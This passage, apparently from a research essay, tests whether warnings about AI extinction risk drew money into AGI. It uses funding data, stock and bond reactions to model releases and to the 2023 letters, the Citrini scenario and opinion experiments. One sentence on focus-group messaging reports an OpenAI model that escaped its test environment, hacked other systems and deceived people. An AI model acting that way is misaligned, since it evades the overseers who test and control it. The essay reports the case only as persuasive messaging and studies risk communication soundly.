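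The dates of the deals support the second step of Swoboda and colleagues' argument. The largest investment of 2023 and the funding gap between AI and other start-ups both came after ChatGPT's release and before that year's warnings. Swoboda and colleagues use only the annual total, which cannot show this timing, so their conclusion has stronger support than they present.

Their claim that there is no evidence is weaker. A lack of evidence counts against an effect only if somebody has looked for the effect in a way that would probably have found it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes this precise:

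odds after = odds before × P(nothing found | effect) ÷ P(nothing found | no effect)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the warnings raised investment. If nobody has studied the question, the lack of evidence for an effect shouldn't change that estimate. If a study would detect a real effect 80% of the time and report a nonexistent one 5% of the time, a null result multiplies the odds by 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21, which lowers the estimate to 17%. If the study would detect a real effect only 20% of the time, a null result lowers the estimate only to 46%. Swoboda and colleagues cite no study of the question, and the funding figures available for 2023 are closer to the weaker study than to the stronger one.

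Altman's email of May 2015 and Tallinn's stated reasons for backing Anthropic are evidence that fear of AI led some people to found or fund labs before 2023. The claim that there is "no evidence" is therefore also wrong if it covers those years. ChatGPT's release can't explain either case, because both came before it.

Swoboda and colleagues also point out that discussion of existential risk need not present AI as all-powerful, citing a paper on AI and biological weapons. But few investors read such papers. They probably did hear about the pause letter, which includes the question of whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

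Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and his affiliation is listed on the title page. The institute would look bad if its letter had attracted money to the labs it wanted to stop. This is a reason to check the argument, which anyone can do because it relies on publicly available figures. Uuk's employer doesn't make the ChatGPT explanation less plausible, though it might help explain why the authors settled for "no evidence" without looking harder.

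### Capital spending in 2025 and 2026

Since 2023, the largest sums have come from companies that the AI Index series leaves out. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft pay for data centres, chips and power from their own budgets. Together they spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) lists planned 2026 spending of about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is roughly $740 billion, some of it for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

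At that rate, the four companies spend $25.2 billion, the total generative AI funding of 2023, in about twelve days. The warnings can't have attracted all of that funding, because $10.3 billion of it came from the two deals made before the pause letter. If a tenth of the remaining $15 billion would have stayed out of AI without the warnings, which is a generous assumption, the extra $1.5 billion would equal about 18 hours of the four companies' capital spending in 2026. Generative AI funding was growing by some $22 billion a year, so $1.5 billion would have brought that growth forward by less than four weeks.

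Early funding can have a large effect relative to its size, and the money that investors concerned about AI risk put into Anthropic's first two rounds may have had such an effect. But by autumn 2023 Amazon and Google were competing to invest in the company, so an extra billion dollars from an investor prompted by the extinction statement would probably have made little difference to it.

The warnings could have had a larger effect by changing the minds of the executives who set these budgets. If they raised the four companies' 2026 spending by 1%, that would be $7.4 billion, almost five times the $1.5 billion in the example, yet impossible to see in the totals. But these executives can judge how useful AI is from their own researchers, customers and sales figures, and a three-year-old open letter would have had to add something to that evidence to affect their spending. By early 2026, OpenAI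 was taking in revenue at a rate of about $25 billion a year and Anthropic about $19 billion, according to Stanford HAI.

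## Stock and bond prices after warnings and model releases

Share and bond prices can change within minutes of news, so they can show separate reactions to events only days apart. GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023 and the first reports of the pause letter on 29 March fall in the same month, so monthly funding data can't separate their effects, but daily prices cover the ten full trading days between them.

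Share prices are a limited measure of how warnings affect investment in AGI because most of the leading labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were not publicly traded in 2023. Investors could buy shares in Alphabet, which owned DeepMind, or Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, but both companies earned most of their money from other businesses. As a hypothetical example, if a warning added $3 billion to the value of a private lab, and a company worth $2 trillion owned half of that lab, the company's shares should rise by 0.075%, far less than they move on an ordinary day.

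A higher share price also doesn't directly give a company money. It can still speed up AI development, because the company can raise money or pay staff by issuing new shares on better terms. Prices are therefore better evidence of what investors believe than of how much AI development they fund.

### AI-exposed shares around model releases

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied how share prices respond to new AI models. They built an index of AI use from weekly growth in usage, spending and customers at OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models. They measured each company's exposure by how strongly its shares had moved with this index over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for the wider market. They compared the most exposed fifth of companies with the least exposed fifth.

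One study covered 29 model releases by five leading developers between 2024 and 2026. From the day of the release to five trading days later, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7%. Adjusting for company size, recent price trends and other factors known to affect returns reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was statistically significant only at the 10% level. The response to 36 releases by other developers was weaker.

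A company can be "exposed" without making AI. AppLovin, which helps app developers advertise, had the highest exposure in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The chip maker AMD had one of the most negative exposures, and the average for high-technology companies was close to zero. The result suggests that new models change investors' views about which businesses will do well as AI use grows, but not that investors put more money into AGI.

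The most exposed shares also beat the others in weeks without a leading release, by an average of 0.34% a week, so a 0.3% lead in the week after a warning would be ordinary. Public attention, the most obvious thing a warning adds, probably doesn't explain the overall gap, which did not shrink when Borri and colleagues adjusted their exposure estimates for Google searches about AI.

Andrews and Farboodi studied the share price of Nvidia, which sells chips to several of the leading labs, around 30 model releases. The price mostly moved as it did around placebo dates. If any effect of model releases is that hard to detect, any effect of an open letter will probably be harder to detect.

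### Bond yields and beliefs about AGI

Government bond yields, the returns investors get for lending to the government, may reflect what investors expect from AI. People who think AGI will make them much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who think it will kill them. Both groups would want a higher interest rate before lending money for 30 years. In theory, then, a warning that convinced investors AGI was near should raise long-term yields, whether they expected it to go well or badly.

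Andrews and Farboodi found the opposite after model releases. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases that coincided with a shift towards earlier predicted dates for general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Using a window of 15 trading days on either side of these releases and correcting for testing many bonds, they found a p-value of 0.007 with random placebo dates and 0.030 with the sliding test. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13 releases. The results were similar when they left out any single release date, so the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank just before GPT-4's release can't explain them.

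The meaning of the fall is much less clear. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 3 points, so investors would need to have started with an estimate of at least 3% a year, which is hard to believe. Alternatively, investors may have expected consumption to grow more slowly. AI may also have shifted wealth towards rich shareholders, who save more and buy more bonds.

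Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether changing beliefs about extreme outcomes could explain the whole movement in bond prices. Neither ordinary nor inflation-protected bonds have any value to an investor who is dead, so a change in the fear of extinction alone should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. For longer-term bonds, the ratio did change around model releases. A researcher could run the same test on bond prices around the extinction statement.

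Björkegren also studied open models, which anyone can download and modify. Thirty-year yields were 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower 15 trading days after a closed model's release than 15 days before it. Around open releases, they rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points. Yields on inflation-protected bonds moved in the same directions, but only a little over half as much. Across all 47 releases, the change was indistinguishable from zero.

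Forecasts of AGI's arrival shifted by similar amounts around open and closed releases. If yields depended only on how soon investors expected AGI, they should also have moved similarly around both types of release. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that coincided with earlier AGI forecasts and those that coincided with later ones, although Andrews and Farboodi found their effect mainly in the first group.

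It is therefore unclear how bond yields should move after a warning that makes AGI seem nearer. Theory predicts a rise, but the evidence from closed models suggests a fall. Metaculus forecasts may be a better test of belief. If the expected date of AGI moved closer just after the extinction statement, when no leading lab had released a major model for weeks, the statement may have changed some forecasters' minds. Few of these forecasters run investment funds, however, so their views may not reflect those of investors.

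### An event study of the 2023 warnings

Nobody seems to have published an event study of the pause letter or the extinction statement. The closest research is about newspaper coverage. Shen (2026) collected 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles on AI risk from 2016 to 2025 for *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* Shen sorted their main subjects into categories of risk and tested whether shares that tend to rise with news in a category earn higher returns.

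Only the misinformation category was reliably associated with returns, by about half a percentage point a month. Peaks in that category mostly reflected laws and other government action on AI, so investors may have been responding to policy. Shen never tested the category for AI safety and system failures because the sorting method gave it no weight. The study therefore does not show whether warnings about losing control of AI affect share prices.

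An event study of the 2023 warnings would start with three dates:

| Warning | First trading day | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter and Yudkowsky's essay | Wednesday 29 March | GPT-4 on 14 March; bank failures earlier in the month |
| Hinton's resignation | Monday 1 May | JPMorgan's purchase of the failed First Republic Bank, the same day |
| Extinction statement | Tuesday 30 May | Nvidia's sales forecast on 24 May and new products on 29 May; a weekend deal on the US debt limit |

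A study of stock prices should cover a short window, perhaps the day of the warning and the next day. One group would be Alphabet and Microsoft, which have links to AGI labs, and another would be companies that sell ordinary AI products. Both would be compared with technology companies whose stocks respond similarly to interest rates but which earn little from AI. If the warnings advertised AGI, Alphabet and Microsoft should gain the most. If both AI groups rose equally, the warnings may only have drawn attention to AI in general.

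Nvidia's rise to a trillion-dollar value on the day of the extinction statement is very weak evidence that the statement had any effect. Nvidia had published its forecast after trading closed on 24 May, three trading days before the statement. It then announced new products on 29 May, when US markets were closed, so investors there first reacted to them on the day of the statement.

Good placebo dates for Nvidia would be the third trading day after each of its other quarterly reports, but three years of reports provide only 12. Even if Nvidia did better on 30 May 2023 than on all 12, the p-value would be 1/13, or about 0.08. Random dates would provide a larger sample but would not account for the forecast.

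The study could also miss large effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the abnormal return of the first group has a standard deviation of 0.8% a day. Over two days, this becomes:

0.8 × √2 ≈ 1.13%

To have an 80% chance of being detected, the effect of a single warning must be 2.8 times the standard error, or about 3.2%. Pooling the three dates reduces this to 3.2 ÷ √3 ≈ 1.8%. If the companies are worth $4 trillion together, 1.8% is $72 billion, so a null result would not rule out an effect worth tens of billions of dollars.

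A positive result would be hard to interpret too. Investors might buy Microsoft after the extinction statement because they believed AGI was near, or because they expected new rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Others might sell because they feared those rules would limit Microsoft as well. The buying and selling could cancel out, leaving the price unchanged even though many investors had changed their minds.

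Some investors might also buy AI shares as insurance. Chen (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve, reasoned that technology shares would probably rise in a huge AI disruption, so owning them could partly make up for losing a job. Fear would then increase demand for AI shares, which is a form of the awareness mechanism. This insurance makes sense for someone who expects mass unemployment, but little sense for someone who expects extinction, because no investor would survive to benefit.

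### The Citrini scenario

In February 2026, investors reacted to a warning about AI's effect on the economy. On Sunday 22 February, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written with Alap Shah in the form of a memo from June 2028. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the plot. AI agents replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Companies spend the savings on more AI, which leads to more layoffs. Former professionals default on their mortgages, unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 falls by 38%.

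The essay is a borderline case of a warning. In its preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, the writers call it "a scenario, not a prediction" and hope it will leave readers better prepared. It concerns the economy rather than human survival, but it describes extremely capable AI within about two years. It was also written for investors, the readers best placed to put money into AI if warnings have that effect. Citrini had built its following partly by identifying promising AI investments early, and its founder, James van Geelen, had recently claimed a gain of more than 200% since May 2023, according to Fortune (2026).

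On Monday the Dow Jones index fell by 822 points, or 1.7%, and the S&P 500 by 1.0%, according to CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). Some individual shares fell much further:

| Company | Change on 23 February | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | −13.1% | Anthropic's announcement of a tool for updating old software |
| CrowdStrike | −9.9% | Weeks of selling in software shares |
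| KKR | −8.9% | Another asset manager's limits on withdrawals |
| American Express | −7.2% | Tariffs and the general fall in the market |
| Mastercard | −5.8% | Tariffs and the general fall in the market |

*The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) lists IBM's fall, its worst in a day since 2000, among the essay's effects. A better explanation is Anthropic's announcement the same day that its coding tool could automate much of the analysis needed to modernise COBOL, an old programming language. According to TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down*, maintaining COBOL systems is a $30 billion market and some of IBM's most profitable work. Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) and Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* also attribute IBM's fall to Anthropic's announcement.

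IBM's fall also makes the Dow's 822-point drop misleading. The index weights companies by share price, and a $1 change in any company's share price moves it by about six points, so IBM's drop of nearly $34 accounts for roughly 200 points. Tariffs probably caused some of the rest. President Trump had announced a 10% tariff on Friday and raised it to 15% on Saturday. Tension between the US and Iran was also rising.

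The card companies' share prices are the best evidence that the essay had an effect. According to *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026), news reports listed Visa and Mastercard among the businesses that AI agents would disrupt in the scenario. Neither seems to have had bad news of its own that day comparable to IBM's. If American Express normally moves one for one with the S&P 500, its abnormal return was about −6.2%, which tariffs are unlikely to explain. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests this may have been the first AI-related market fall "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

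However, investors had already spent weeks looking for companies that AI might hurt. Sosnick describes earlier waves of selling in insurance brokers, wealth managers, estate agents and logistics companies. The essay may have influenced which shares investors sold on Monday more than it created their fear.

A small event study in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), which uses 24 February as one of its dates, found that share prices fell sharply at only some of the companies that attracted unusual attention. But its main window runs from 23 to 25 February, so it also includes the tariff news and Anthropic's announcement.

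### Citadel Securities' reply

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal by Frank Flight on 24 February. Flight's *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) points out that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year before, and that the share of people using AI daily at work was fairly stable. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, because reorganising a company is expensive and the most profitable uses come first. Companies would not necessarily adopt self-improving AI as fast as it improves.

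Flight also argues that computing power limits how many workers AI can replace. Automating most office work would take far more computing power than people use now, and the extra demand would raise its price. Companies would keep their workers wherever computing cost more than labor.

His main economic objection is that output can't keep growing while total demand collapses. If companies produce more, consumers, businesses, governments or foreigners must buy it. Owners of AI companies would spend or reinvest some of their profits, and democratic governments would probably tax and redistribute some of the rest.

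This is a good argument against Citrini's full spiral but a weaker one against serious harm to workers. Lichtenberg reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised the "Engels' pause", a period of the Industrial Revolution when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. Flight's data on jobs and AI use also cover early 2026, more than two years before the scenario is set.

### What happened to AI companies

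The awareness mechanism predicts that the essay would raise the shares of companies that build AI or supply its builders. Flight's argument about computing power gives believers in the scenario a reason to buy shares in chip makers, since replacing millions of office workers would take an enormous number of chips. In the extracts quoted in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a forum post about the essay, early layoffs raise profits and the S&P 500 approaches 8,000 by October 2026, before the crash, so believers also had a reason to buy shares more broadly on Monday and sell them in the autumn.

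Yet semiconductor shares were down by midday on Monday, according to Sosnick. Only utilities, energy, health care and consumer staples had gained. Utilities and energy companies benefit from AI spending because data centres need power, so their gains could fit the mechanism. But health care and consumer staples don't benefit in the same way. The simpler explanation is that investors were moving into businesses that AI seemed unlikely to hurt.

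This is some evidence against the mechanism, at least as an immediate effect. A vivid account of powerful AI reached thousands of investors over a weekend. On Monday they sold shares in companies that AI might ruin, but they don't seem to have rushed to buy shares in the companies that would build it. However, investors had less to learn from the essay in 2026 than they would have had from a similar one in 2014. The tariffs could also have lowered chip makers' share prices and hidden a small positive effect.

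A longer window would give slower investors time to act, but Nvidia was due to report its results later that week. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private, so the essay's effect on their value is unknown. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, in the offering that Quiroz-Gutierrez described, so researchers can directly measure how future warnings affect the share price of a company trying to build AGI.

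## What warnings do to the people who read them

Experiments can show how a warning changes what individual readers think, which can't be inferred from share prices. Researchers have often measured fear of AI, but rarely belief in its power, and almost never the wish to build it.

### Experiments with news headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice.

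One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, that presented AI as an existential threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that all the texts would have the same tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group, with p-values adjusted for the large number of tests.

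| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
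| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from current harms and found no consistent sign that it does. The first three rows matter most for the awareness mechanism. An effect of 0.25 is equivalent to a quarter of readers moving up one point while the rest did not move. So reading five headlines can make AI seem somewhat more capable of catastrophe, though the effect on the ten-point scale was smaller relative to the scale's length and could easily be due to chance.

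The capability question is also ambiguous. Participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, so a higher rating could mean that AI seemed more capable or only that disaster seemed more likely. And because the control group read nothing, some of the effect may come from reading anything about AI, not from the warnings in particular.

The second experiment included a better measure, the "perceived power of AI", and also measured feelings toward AI and support for regulating it. The article's main text gives no results for these three outcomes, but Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so anyone could check whether readers of the existential headlines came to see AI as more powerful and to like it more.

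### An evening at Harvard

A longer, more personal warning might do more than five headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end.

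About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went on largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

That jump exaggerates the change. Participants chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move by a whole range at a time, and a few people can be enough to move it. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer at all. Newcomers moved the most:

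| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This pattern fits the idea that early warnings had more influence than later ones, since nearly everyone was a newcomer in 2014. But it is based on only nine newcomers who moved up and two experts who moved down.

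The survey had no control group, so nobody knows how the same audience would have answered after an hour with a speaker who thought AI was safe. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate before it began was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with him, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people who answered the first survey did not answer the second. Most importantly, the survey asked about danger and priorities, not whether anyone now expected AGI sooner or wanted it more.

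*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a poll by the research group AI Impacts, shows why a control matters. Americans estimated the risk from AI, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest did not change it, for an average rise of 1.3 percentage points. Participants rated a dummy argument, that AI might contribute substantially to music production, the third most compelling of the eleven.

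In a small earlier round, each argument came with counterarguments, and three times as many people lowered their estimate of the risk as raised it. News stories about the pause letter often quoted its critics, so they may have reassured some readers. The argument that experts take the risk seriously was the least effective at raising estimates, and it is the only argument in the extinction statement.

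Asking people directly whether a text changed their minds gives much larger numbers. In a pilot experiment by Wilson, 79% of participants said they became more concerned after about three minutes of reading. This is weak evidence because the question is leading.

### Whether frightened readers want AGI

The little evidence on whether warnings make people want AGI mostly suggests that they make people more cautious. In a 2021 experiment, 58% of people who read no message about AI supported its development, compared with 55% of those who read one sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". The difference is tiny, but under the awareness mechanism support should have risen. Another experiment gave 500 Dutch and American adults articles or videos about extinction risk from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5%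 to 20.3%, but the share who wanted the military involved in developing AI did not rise.

Many Americans already believe that advanced AI is near, which is the belief that warnings supposedly spread. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 49% of US adults expect expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expect superhuman AI within five. As the title suggests, this has not made them eager for it. The institute campaigns for such restrictions and ran the survey itself, so the exact level of support is somewhat suspect, but clever wording could not easily hide widespread enthusiasm for superintelligence.

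One result is more compatible with the idea that warnings increase interest in AGI. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, based on an Oxford master's dissertation, describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans. Fear was a major reason for supporting a pause in AI development, but strong emotions, whether hopeful or fearful, also made people more likely to read up on the subject. Someone who reads up on AI risk will also read about what AGI could do, and might come to any view of it.

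### Extinction compared with nearer harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that extinction is a poor subject for mobilising the public. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the best and the worst at prompting action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and only fourth even among 18- to 24-year-olds.

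They explain this partly by people's reluctance to think about death and partly by their lack of personal experience of anything comparable to an AI takeover. They admit they have not tested these explanations for AI.

The method can only rank messages against each other, so one theme would have finished last even if all 18 messages had been rousing. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health score. The lead author and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which specialises in communicating AI risk, and the paper recommends the kind of campaign that such an organisation would run. But they accept that extinction is a real danger, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail.

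If extinction bores most people, as this finding suggests, then warnings about it would do little to encourage restraint or to increase interest in AGI, at least among the general public.

Company heads know the technology, so their warnings should be especially good advertising. The research firm Engagious tested such warnings in focus groups in July 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings by Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August the firm replaced them with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. The story persuaded people far more, though Engagious had also rewritten other parts of the script. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, but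 most of them supported a binding international agreement. A separate script promising miracles in health, food and the economy mostly met with disbelief.

Survey data also suggest that events matter more than warnings. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the share of Americans who name AI, without prompting, among the three likeliest causes of human extinction. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement both came between the April 2023 and April 2024 surveys, yet the share rose by only 3 points, which could easily be chance with about 300 respondents. The Observatory suspects that faster AI progress and news of misbehaving AI systems explain the latest rise.

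### AI researchers as readers

None of these participants were likely to build AGI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the closest thing to an experiment on people who might. It surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. Field randomly gave each of them one of four texts: a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning by Bill Joy about technology in general, an extract from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

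Participants rated nine statements before and after reading. Two of these, that existing methods can produce AGI and that AGI is too far away to worry about, are close to the belief a warning must change. Field found a slight trend towards more concern about catastrophe, but no text had a significant effect.

The study was too small to reliably detect anything but large effects. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. With a typical standard deviation of 1.2 points, a simple comparison of two groups that size would reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on a five-point scale, which is four times the effect of the headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading makes smaller effects easier to detect, but not enough to make up for the small sample.

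Field also asked when people should build AGI, with answers ranging from never to as fast as possible. This is almost the right question for testing the awareness mechanism, but Field compares the answers by profession rather than by which text people had read.

Earlier interviews weakly suggest that discussing the danger can make AGI seem more plausible. In early 2022 Vael Gates talked with 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks. Thirty of them said at some point that AGI would never happen, but nine of those also estimated when it would. Four of the nine cases were checked, and in each the estimate came later in the conversation, which suggests that these researchers had changed their minds. But Gates had also discussed AI progress with them, and that may have persuaded them rather than the arguments about risk.

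Five or six months later, 15% of the researchers said the interview had led them to do something new at work. According to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, this was a yes-or-no question, so the answers don't show whether anyone had turned to safety research or to building AGI faster. The same analysis found that the most cited researchers tended to be more sympathetic to the arguments about risk and to expect AGI sooner.

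Musk's investment in DeepMind showed that fear of AI doesn't stop everyone from funding it. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* gives a journalist's account of time spent among Silicon Valley's AI researchers, some of whom think their technology might kill everyone and are building it anyway. But those researchers may have gone into AI before they became afraid of it.

### Average readers and rare ones

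The experiments mostly measure how the average member of the public responds, but the narrow form of the awareness mechanism needs only a few founders, engineers, investors or officials. The two can point in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people read a warning:

| Response | Readers | Change in AI funding per reader | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes more cautious and cancels a chatbot subscription | 300,000 | −$20 | −$6 million |
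| Does nothing | 699,990 | $0 | $0 |
| Puts money into an AGI lab that would not otherwise have received it | 10 | +$10 million | +$100 million |

The warning made 30,000 people more cautious for every one it turned into an investor, yet it added $94 million to AI funding. An experiment would correctly find that the warning made people more cautious, but it would almost certainly miss the added funding. Even with 10,800 participants, the total across Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments, it would have only about a 10% chance of including any of the new investors.

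If one more reader is an official who writes a rule that keeps $150 million out of AI, then by the same arithmetic the warning reduces funding by $56 million overall. So neither the average response nor a story about one founder can settle whether warnings increase or reduce funding.

There is some reason to think that responses are this uneven. Trippenbach and colleagues write of the AI safety community that "we were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", and they consider its members unusual for that reason. The warnings changed these people's careers, though they have little effect on most people. Most of them presumably turned to safety, but it would be surprising if nobody with the same temperament had decided to build AGI. When Field asked participants what was wrong with the text they had read, one complained that the United States was copying Europe's restrictions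 while enemy nations were overtaking it.

### An experiment on engineers and investors

A better test would recruit people who could actually speed up AGI, such as machine learning engineers and professional investors, and randomly give each of them one of four texts of equal length:

1. A warning about extinction that says nothing about dates or capabilities, like the extinction statement but longer.
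2. A warning that also forecasts powerful AI within a few years, like *AI 2027*.
3. The same forecast with the danger removed.
4. An article about something else.

If the second and third texts have the same effect, the forecast attracts people and the danger adds nothing. If the first text makes people more eager to build AGI than the fourth does, the danger itself attracts them.

The researchers should ask when participants expect AGI, how valuable it would be, and how soon people should build it. They should also observe what participants do. Engineers could choose whether to send their details to a recruiter for an AGI lab, a safety organization or an ordinary software company. Investors could divide real money between a fund of AI companies and a general share fund. A year later, the researchers could check who had changed jobs or made new investments in AI.

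The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 5% of engineers would contact the AGI lab anyway, and a warning raises this to 8%. Detecting the change 80% of the time would take about 1,050 people per text, or 4,200 in all. Field got responses from about one in ten people invited, so at that rate the researchers would have to invite about 42,000 engineers. If the warning led only one more engineer in a thousand to contact the lab, they would need about 750,000 people per text, which is infeasible.

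Researchers would therefore have to rely mainly on changes in belief, which are probably more common than changes of career. With 1,050 people per text, they could detect a shift of about 0.15 points on a five-point scale. They should also compare how many people in each group give the most extreme answer, that AGI should come as fast as possible. If a warning makes most engineers more cautious but a few much keener, the average won't show the second effect.

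Finding suitable participants is harder now than it would have been in 2014, because almost every AI engineer has already read some warnings. An experiment on them would measure the effect of one more warning. First-year students and investors who have never worked in technology would be more like the early readers of *Superintelligence*, though few of them could start an AI lab next year.

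## How talk of catastrophe reached national security policy

Researchers cannot randomly choose which national leaders hear warnings about AI, so the evidence about governments consists of speeches, official documents and accounts by people close to the decisions. The effect of warnings on a few officials could still matter more than their effect on all the engineers and investors in an experiment, because officials can pay for data centres, cut off a rival's supply of chips or decide not to regulate.

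### From danger to a race

Warnings that AGI could be decisive or deadly allegedly persuade officials that whoever controls it will have power over everyone else, and that their own country must therefore develop it first.

The idea in the second step comes partly from the literature on AI risk. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a forum post, traces the term "decisive strategic advantage" to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where it means a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the term caught on in American policy circles after ChatGPT's release, along with the belief that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly.

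The third step doesn't follow from the second. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions that make a race attractive also make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give the United States a decisive military advantage, China would have a strong reason to prevent that, by force if necessary. Hurrying would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI.

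An official could accept all of this and still choose to race. Suppose the rival will carry on whatever happens, and let:

- *V* be the value of winning, *D* the damage if the rival wins, and *C* the damage if AI escapes human control.
- *p* be the chance of winning a race in which AI stays under control.
- *q*ᵣ be the chance that AI escapes if both countries race, and *q*ₐ the chance if only the rival goes ahead.

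Comparing the expected results of racing and abstaining gives:

advantage of racing = (1 − *q*ᵣ) × *p* × (*V* + *D*) − (*q*ᵣ − *q*ₐ) × (*C* − *D*)

If racing doesn't change the chance of losing control, the second part is zero and racing looks better no matter how large *C* is. As an example with invented numbers, suppose *p* = 0.5, *V* = *D* = 1, *C* = 10 and *q*ᵣ = 20%. If abstaining would reduce the risk from 20% to 10%, the advantage of racing is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so the official should abstain. If abstaining would reduce the risk only to 15%, the advantage is 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35, so the official should race.

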